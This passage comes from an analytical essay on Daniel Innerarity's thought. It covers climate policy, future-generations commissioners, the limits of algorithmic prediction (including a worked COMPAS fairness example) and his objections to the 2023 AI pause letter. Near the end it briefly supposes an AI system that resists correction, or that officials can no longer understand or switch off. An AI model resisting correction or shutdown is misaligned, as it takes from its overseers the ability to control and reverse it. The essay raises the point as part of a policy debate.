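Innerarity can reply, with good reason, that he is not proposing politics without sides. Iranzo reads the 2009 book as treating disagreement as the essence of democracy, and in 2020 Innerarity writes that there is no political life without competition and conflict. He adds that the contract between generations is political, not technical, and that attempts to depoliticise it are bound to fail. He says that labels such as left and right make the world seem more orderly than it is, but he accepts that voters need such simplifications.

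### The scheme applied to climate policy

The book mentions climate change only in passing, but Williston applied its theory to the subject. He starts with two camps. One wants to retreat from a complex global economy, as the scientist James Lovelock proposed with his "sustainable retreat". The other thinks climate change is just an engineering problem and no reason to slow down. Williston thinks the result is inertia beneath a great deal of activity, such as endless summits and ever more alarming reports. This is a good example of Innerarity's false mobility.

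Williston then draws two lessons. The first is to accept uncertainty and stay flexible when the climate produces surprises. He thinks efforts to limit warming have already failed, so little is left to do except adapt. The second is to free politics from ideology, bureaucratic inertia and nostalgia for historical necessity, so that people can discuss the options candidly and act on them quickly.

His pessimism about limiting emissions does not follow from Innerarity's theory. Prospective responsibility covers omissions, so a government that gives up on reducing emissions has made a decision that it must justify. It would find this difficult, because further emissions do harm even after a target has been missed. According to figures in González-Ricoy's article, between 17% and 33% of the carbon dioxide that people emit today will still be in the atmosphere in a thousand years.

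The other steps come from Innerarity's general proposals, and a carbon tax shows how they fit together, though neither he nor Williston proposes one. Foresight would begin with a range of outcomes. In González-Ricoy's summary, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change estimated in 2014 that, without further efforts, the world would be 2 to 4°C warmer by 2100 than in 1986–2005 and the sea would rise by 0.5 to 0.7 metres. A port authority could start comparing sea walls using that range, without knowing the exact figure.

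The economist William Nordhaus estimated in 2008 that a tax of $27 per tonne of carbon, rising to $90 by 2050, would pay for itself through the damage it prevented. A parliament that adopted the tax as a hypothesis would publish the fall in emissions it expected and set a date for reviewing the rate. Responsibility for omissions also means counting the cost of having no climate policy. The *Stern Review*, a 2007 report on the economics of climate change, estimated that inaction would cost 5% to 20% of global output a year, against about 1% for cutting emissions.

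Chronopolitics has to connect annual budgets with a greenhouse gas that lasts for centuries. One way is to reserve the revenue for green technology. González-Ricoy says this makes it easier for journalists and citizens to notice if a later government spends the money on something else. Parliament could also set emissions targets every few years but leave open which technologies will meet them. A post-heroic government would not wait for one great treaty or leader to solve the problem.

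The size of the tax depends largely on how much weight to give future damage, which none of this settles. At a discount rate of 4% a year, which Nordhaus's estimate uses, $100 of damage a century from now counts as about $2 today, compared with about $37 at 1%. Innerarity would have the public deliberate on this choice instead of leaving it to economists, but the people deliberating are the ones who gain from the higher rate.

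### From white papers to commissioners

Innerarity's essay names only a few concrete instruments: white papers, comparative evaluations of education, checks on publicity and transparency, observatories that monitor a problem over time, and commitments that outlast a legislature. Most of these provide information that people are free to ignore, and only the commitments bind a government.

Innerarity is cautious about most of the stronger measures discussed in the 2020 book. Longer parliamentary terms would give voters fewer chances to hold politicians to account, and he doubts they would make politicians much more far-sighted. Term limits don't guarantee far-sightedness either. He is more hopeful about specialised bodies, such as Finland's parliamentary committee for the future. González-Ricoy considers Finland the most representative case, with a foresight system that dates from the early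 1990s and has been a model for other countries, including Wales.

Hungary and Wales gave the job to a single official, with very different powers:

| | Hungary's ombudsman for future generations | Wales's commissioner for future generations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Created | 2008 | 2015 |
| Main powers | Enter private property to investigate, suspend administrative actions, ask the constitutional court to act | Investigate and assess public bodies, make recommendations, publish a report the year before Welsh elections |
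| Later history | Became part of a general ombudsman's office in 2012 | First commissioner opposed a motorway that the government later dropped |

The Hungarian office could block government actions, but it lasted only four years in its original form. The Welsh commissioner has to rely mostly on persuasion. Sophie Howe, the first to hold the post, publicly opposed a planned motorway near Newport, and the Welsh government abandoned it in 2019. The government cited cost and environmental damage, so it is hard to tell how much her opposition influenced the decision.

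The Welsh model is closer to Innerarity's theory, because a report published before an election gives voters and parties something to debate. The Hungarian model offers more protection but raises what González-Ricoy calls the counter-majoritarian difficulty, since an unelected official can block elected ones. Innerarity accepts some delegation to independent bodies if it is limited in time and scope and later majorities can reverse it.

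That condition makes such bodies more democratic but also easier to abolish. His 2020 list of notable examples includes Britain's Sustainable Development Commission, which the government had closed in 2011. Politicians are least likely to close such a body when they think voters would miss it. Innerarity recognises that institutions can reduce short-sightedness only modestly unless the political culture also values the future.

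## How does this theory bear on Innerarity's views of algorithmic prediction and long-term AI risk?

Companies and governments increasingly use predictive analytics, which uses statistical patterns in past data to estimate such things as how many hospital beds a city will need or whether a borrower will repay. In *Predicting the past*, Innerarity (2023) agrees that politics should react less and anticipate more, but he thinks these predictions are a poor guide for a democracy, even though they seem to address the short-sightedness he complains of. He bases this view on the reasons why, as he sees it, they come true too often and also fail too often.

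### Predictions that come true too often

An algorithm that learns from past data works as long as the world stays roughly as it was. But people act on predictions, which changes the world. A prediction may therefore come true partly because somebody believed it. The sociologist Robert Merton called this a self-fulfilling prophecy in 1948. Suppose a bank's model rates a shopkeeper as likely to default. The bank charges her more interest, and the higher payments make her default, as the model predicted. This is performative prediction, in which a prediction changes the outcome it describes.

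A forecast can also prevent the event it predicts. A health ministry that expects an epidemic may vaccinate enough people to stop it. Innerarity counts this as another way of being right, since the forecast was meant to prevent the event. Sometimes attempts at prevention cause what people feared, as when an escalation meant to deter a war starts one. He concludes that it is hard to tell in advance whether a gloomy forecast will spur people to act or discourage them.

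If so, a good record of accuracy is weak evidence that a model has captured how the world works. But the bank could test its model by lending on normal terms to a random sample of the applicants the model would reject and seeing how many repay. The problem also arises only where people react to forecasts. Forecasting a storm does not change its course, and Innerarity accepts that extrapolating from the past works well for natural disasters.

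### Predictions that fail

Innerarity borrows his explanation of the failures from the cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster, who held that social prediction works only for activities trivial enough to be immune to change. Von Foerster mocked professional futurists for imagining a future with more cars, wider highways and bigger bombs, in which only the quantities change. Innerarity adds that successful predictions get publicity and money while people mostly ignore the mistaken ones, so people expect more of the technology than they should.

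His main example of a failure is a Dutch system for detecting welfare fraud. According to the 2023 article, in 2021 the system treated mistakes on forms as attempted fraud, so it punished people who had trouble with a digital portal as severely as real fraudsters. In *Common sense is the great difference between human and artificial intelligence*, an interview with the Universitat Oberta de Catalunya, he says instead that the benefits system rejected applications from migrants with poor Dutch.

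The two versions could describe the same events, but losing an application differs from being punished for fraud. Innerarity identifies neither the benefit nor a source, so the case is better as an illustration than as evidence. He also says that a human would have understood the mistake immediately. That may be true of a patient official with time to talk to the applicant, but he doesn't compare the case with how officials had handled such forms before.

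### The COMPAS example

COMPAS is a computer program American authorities use to estimate whether a convicted person will reoffend. Innerarity says it cannot treat black and white prisoners equitably, and quotes the journalists Julia Angwin and Jeff Larson of ProPublica to explain why. If two groups reoffend at different rates, a score can be equally predictive for each group or equally wrong for each group, but not both.

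Suppose, for example, that groups A and B have 1,000 people each, and that 500 people in group A and 200 in group B later reoffend.

| | Group A | Group B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People who reoffend | 500 | 200 |
| Reoffenders the score flags | 300 (60%) | 120 (60%) |
| Non-reoffenders the score flags | 200 of 500 (40%) | 80 of 800 (10%) |
| Flagged people who reoffend | 300 of 500 (60%) | 120 of 200 (60%) |

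The score looks fair to a parole board because flagged prisoners have a 60% chance of reoffending whichever group they belong to. But it looks unfair to a prisoner in group A who would never have reoffended, because he is four times as likely to be flagged as a prisoner in group B who also would not have.

The arithmetic makes this unavoidable. The share of non-reoffenders the score wrongly flags equals the share of reoffenders it correctly flags, times the ratio of wrong flags to correct ones, times the ratio of reoffenders to non-reoffenders. For group A that is 0.6 × (0.4/0.6) × (500/500), or 40%. For group B it is 0.6 × (0.4/0.6) × (200/800), or 10%. Only the last ratio differs between the groups, and it doesn't depend on the score.

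A designer could cut the wrong flags in group A to 10%, or 50 people, while still flagging 300 reoffenders. But then 300 of the 350 flagged people in group A would reoffend, or about 86%, against 60% in group B, so the same flag would indicate a different risk in each group.

The example does not quite support Innerarity's view that such discrimination is a property of big data methods, because a judge who sorted prisoners by instinct, with the same success rates, would face the same conflict. It does support his conclusion that such a decision is more than a calculation, because somebody has to choose which inequality to accept. More computing power would remove the need for that choice only if it produced a score that hardly ever erred.

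The figures for reoffending need the same care, because Angwin and Larson refer to how often people were *charged* with new crimes, which depends partly on where the police look. If a high score sends more patrols to a neighbourhood, its residents will face more charges, and the next version of the score will have more data against them.

Innerarity also uses the *Titanic* to show what calculation leaves out. First-class passengers were more likely to survive, so a model could recommend charging them less for travel insurance. He calls this socially absurd because it would penalise everyone else for not being rich enough.

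### The four things that prediction leaves out

Innerarity traces these problems to four absences, of which the absence of the individual affects people most directly. More data only describes more precisely what type of person someone is. He cites a US Federal Trade Commission report about a credit company that lowered a customer's limit because other people who used the same shops had poor repayment records. Other lenders became wary of customers who had seen a marriage counsellor, since a divorce might weaken their finances.

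Algorithmic prediction also leaves out discontinuity. Algorithms are used to find sequences that continue, but crises and inventions break such sequences, sometimes because of tiny differences in the starting conditions. People can break them too, as when someone who has missed payments for years starts paying. Innerarity thinks a democracy depends on citizens being able to question their own preferences and disappoint other people's expectations of them.

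In his point about responsible action, Innerarity distinguishes propensity from causality. A propensity is the probability that someone in a given category will behave in a certain way, whereas criminal law requires proof that a particular person did something. A government that acts on propensities restricts people for what they might do, which Innerarity regards as a threat to the presumption of innocence. This argument is persuasive when a prediction is used to refuse parole. It is less persuasive when a school uses a risk score to find pupils who need tutoring, because offering help does not require proof of guilt.

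The last absence is the open future, which depends partly on what people decide. Innerarity thinks predictive analytics encourages people to ask how things will turn out instead of what they want. It also tends to turn what is usual into a norm, so that anyone who departs from the forecast looks like a problem.

Some forecasts give a parliament more to decide, such as a model that shows how emissions would change under three different carbon taxes. Innerarity's criticism applies to forecasts that name a single outcome and leave out what people could do about it. He says that complex societies need more and better predictions, and that predictions will become more exact when people recognise the limits of prediction.

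### Does machine learning know only the past?

In an interview with Silverio (2025), Innerarity says that predictive technology relies only on past data because there are no data from the future. This is true, but human forecasters have no data from the future either. The argument counts against machines in particular only if they use past data worse than people do.

Rona-Tas (2020), in *Predicting the Future*, gives a reason to think so. Researchers often build a model on half of a sample and test it on the other half. Both halves come from the same period, so a good result shows that the model found a pattern, not that it predicted a change. The actual prediction is the unstated assumption that the pattern will last. Deep learning can recognise a Ford Escort in a picture, but Rona-Tas says nobody would expect it to predict what the car will look like in ten years.

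Rona-Tas also reports a 2000 review of 136 studies that compared experts with statistical models in predicting outcomes such as job performance, suicide and criminal reoffending. The models did at least as well as the experts in all but 6% of the studies. Most of these outcomes have stable patterns, so the result may not extend to foreseeing a war or a financial crisis. But it does suggest that replacing a risk score with an official's judgement will often make predictions worse.

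The claim that algorithms mechanically project the past describes credit scoring better than it describes current language models. Such a model can read this morning's news, compare several explanations and estimate the chance of an event with no close precedent. A fair test would be to have it assign probabilities to future events and score them once the outcomes are known, as forecasting tournaments do with people. Strong results would count against the view that AI can only repeat the past. They would not affect Innerarity's political argument, because people would still have to decide how to vote even if an election could be forecast perfectly.

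In the introduction to *El futuro de la democracia*, Innerarity lists recent events that surprised people, including the pandemic, Brexit and the current wars. He says that societies fail to anticipate crises despite having plenty of predictive technology, and he blames a "gigantic collective distraction". That explanation is partly at odds with the idea that the future is unpredictable. In 2019 he had himself named pandemics as a crisis that was sure to come, so in that case governments had a forecast but did not attend to it.

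### AI taking over politics

In *The epistemic impossibility of an artificial intelligence take-over of democracy*, Innerarity (2023) uses "take-over" to mean algorithms replacing political decision-making, a narrower sense than that of people who fear AI will seize power. He argues that algorithms suit problems with clear goals and plentiful data, while a decision is political when people still do not know what to do after hearing all the evidence and expert advice. He therefore thinks better technology would not remove the need for politics.

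He does not mean "impossible" literally. People might hand over these decisions anyway, and he expects that this would lead to a series of bad decisions on central issues.

Part of this argument is out of date. Innerarity describes AI as working through "if… then" rules and binary categories, and as struggling with context. He told UOC that machines lack common sense and need everything spelled out. Current language models routinely cope with vague requests and missing information. His argument about legitimacy holds up better. A democratic government's authority comes ultimately from its citizens' consent, so an AI that made better decisions than a parliament would still have no right to govern. But neither argument shows that people would be able to stop it, since a system that is bad at politics or has no right to rule can still be hard to remove.

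### The call for a pause

In 2023, scientists and technology executives signed an open letter asking for a six-month pause in AI development. Innerarity opposed the proposal in *Moratoire artificiel* (2023), and most of his reply reappears in the introduction to his 2025 book.

He objects on practical grounds that rival states would not agree to binding rules, that leading companies had no reason to risk their position, and that nobody could say which research should stop. He thinks a pause might also do harm, because developers could continue in secret and patients would wait longer for medical advances. He adds that companies that already had large models would benefit, and that Elon Musk, an early signatory, had dismantled ethics committees in his own companies.

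Diéguez (2026) is similarly suspicious of talk about superintelligence. In this account, technology magnates say that an uncontrolled superintelligence could end humanity and an aligned one could save it, and conclude that governments should leave the matter to them. These are good reasons to distrust some of those who warn of the risk, but they are not evidence about the risk itself. If the magnates are exploiting the risk, that is an argument for regulating them.

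Innerarity also finds the letter inconsistent, asking how six months could be enough to neutralise the threat if it is so serious. But a short delay can be useful without solving the whole problem, and he concedes that a pause would let governments adopt rules before research went further.

His broadest objection is that apocalyptic scenarios exaggerate what AI can do and distract people from the problems it already causes. *Una teoría crítica de la inteligencia artificial* (Innerarity, 2025) keeps this objection, though its introduction omits a sentence from 2023 that called the letter an exercise in alarmism. AI has become far more capable since the letter, so the charge of exaggeration is now much weaker. The charge of distraction does not depend on what AI can do, but it assumes that governments cannot address algorithmic discrimination and prepare for worse dangers at the same time.

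Innerarity does take one of the larger dangers, loss of control, seriously. Both texts list it among the dangers that are now appearing, alongside discrimination, insecure jobs and disinformation. The 2025 introduction calls the growing transfer of human decisions to AI its fundamental problem, and warns against an absolute surrender of sovereignty. The fear is that people will gradually give control away. He does not discuss there the separate fear that an AI system will resist attempts to correct it.

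Human extinction does not come up in the two 2023 articles on AI and politics, the 2025 introduction, or the interviews with Silverio and UOC. The article on take-overs contains the phrase "existential risk" only in a note by the journal's editor. Innerarity told UOC that people's panic about digital technology is out of proportion to reality, and compared his book to a sedative. This is a judgement about public mood and does not imply any estimate of how likely extinction is.

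### The case for acting early

Others have treated the danger as a reason to act now. In *Cómo regular el auge de la IA* (Terrasa, 2023), the computer scientist Stuart Russell warns that creating a superior intelligence could be the greatest event in human history and also the last. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) discusses *AI 2027*, a scenario from April 2025 which predicts that AI will have more impact over the next decade than the Industrial Revolution had. The scenario is based on extrapolations and simulations of current trends, so Innerarity's doubts about extrapolation apply to it too.

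However, early action can be justified without a confident forecast. Suppose, for illustration, that a disaster has a 2% chance of happening and would cost 1,000, which gives an expected loss of 20. A safeguard that costs 5 and halves the chance would cut the expected loss to 10, for a total of 15. It is therefore worth having even though the disaster will probably never happen. Waiting for proof makes sense only if people could still act once they had it.

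Innerarity does not answer this argument in general. He comes closest when he asks whether people are sure that pausing the improvement of AI is less risky than continuing. If a pause drove research into secrecy and raised the chance of disaster to 3%, the total would be 35, and doing nothing would be better. This is a serious objection to a pause, but a much weaker one to compulsory testing or outside inspection, which would make secrecy harder. He favours supervision and regulation, so he disagrees with the signatories more about the means than about whether to act.

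Innerarity is less convincing on how much time there is to learn. He compares the pause to Britain's Red Flag Act of 1865, which required someone to walk in front of every car with a red flag. He says people took some years to understand the risks of speed and to see that they could control cars without keeping them to walking pace. Car accidents, though terrible, leave survivors who can improve the rules. He recognises in his own theory that trial and error does not work for irreparable damage, and the worst harms from AI would be beyond repair.

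### How much comes from the 2009 book?

*Predicting the past* does not cite *El futuro y sus enemigos*. Urteaga (2026) does not mention it either when summarising the chapter on prediction in *Una teoría crítica de la inteligencia artificial* (2025). Innerarity (2020) names *El futuro y sus enemigos* as one of four books that his book on complex democracy draws on, and says that AI, which he has barely sketched there, will give him more to think about. He thus places both subjects in one long project, but he does not derive his view of AI from his theory of the future, so any such derivation is the reader's interpretation.

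In 2009 Innerarity opposed people who treated the direction of change as given, and in 2023 he makes the same complaint about algorithmic forecasts. He still thinks politics begins where calculation ends. He also still worries about speed, and told Silverio that the old debate between left and right has given way to one between haste and deliberation.

The danger Innerarity emphasises has changed. In the earlier book he complains that democracies anticipate too little, while *Predicting the past* criticises institutions for judging people by predictions of what they will do. These views are compatible, since a health ministry can prepare for a pandemic without scoring individual citizens.

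Innerarity's reply to the pause letter is harder to reconcile with his earlier work. In the lecture that preceded the book, he criticised self-styled realists, who would count this summer's heat as more real than climate change. In 2023 he told readers to think about the problems AI causes now and not about a hypothetical future. A minister could have used the same argument in 2007 to put off climate policy. Innerarity could fairly answer that scientists have much better evidence about the climate, but then he would need to assess the evidence for a danger before dismissing it as hypothetical. He also told UOC that the spread of algorithmic decision-making is "unstoppable", the kind of statement about the future he used to criticise.

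*El futuro de la democracia* returns to both subjects. It has a part on technology, with a chapter called "Predecir el pasado", and another on democracy and the future, with chapters on the climate and the "exponential society". Innerarity opens the book by warning against decisions that nobody can change later. He is writing about democracy in general, but his warning suggests a test for uses of AI, which is whether later voters could reverse them. Applying it requires no estimate of the chance of extinction. A city that lets an algorithm allocate school places can go back to its old method next year, but if a state came to depend on a system its officials could no longer understand or switch off, later voters would not have that choice.
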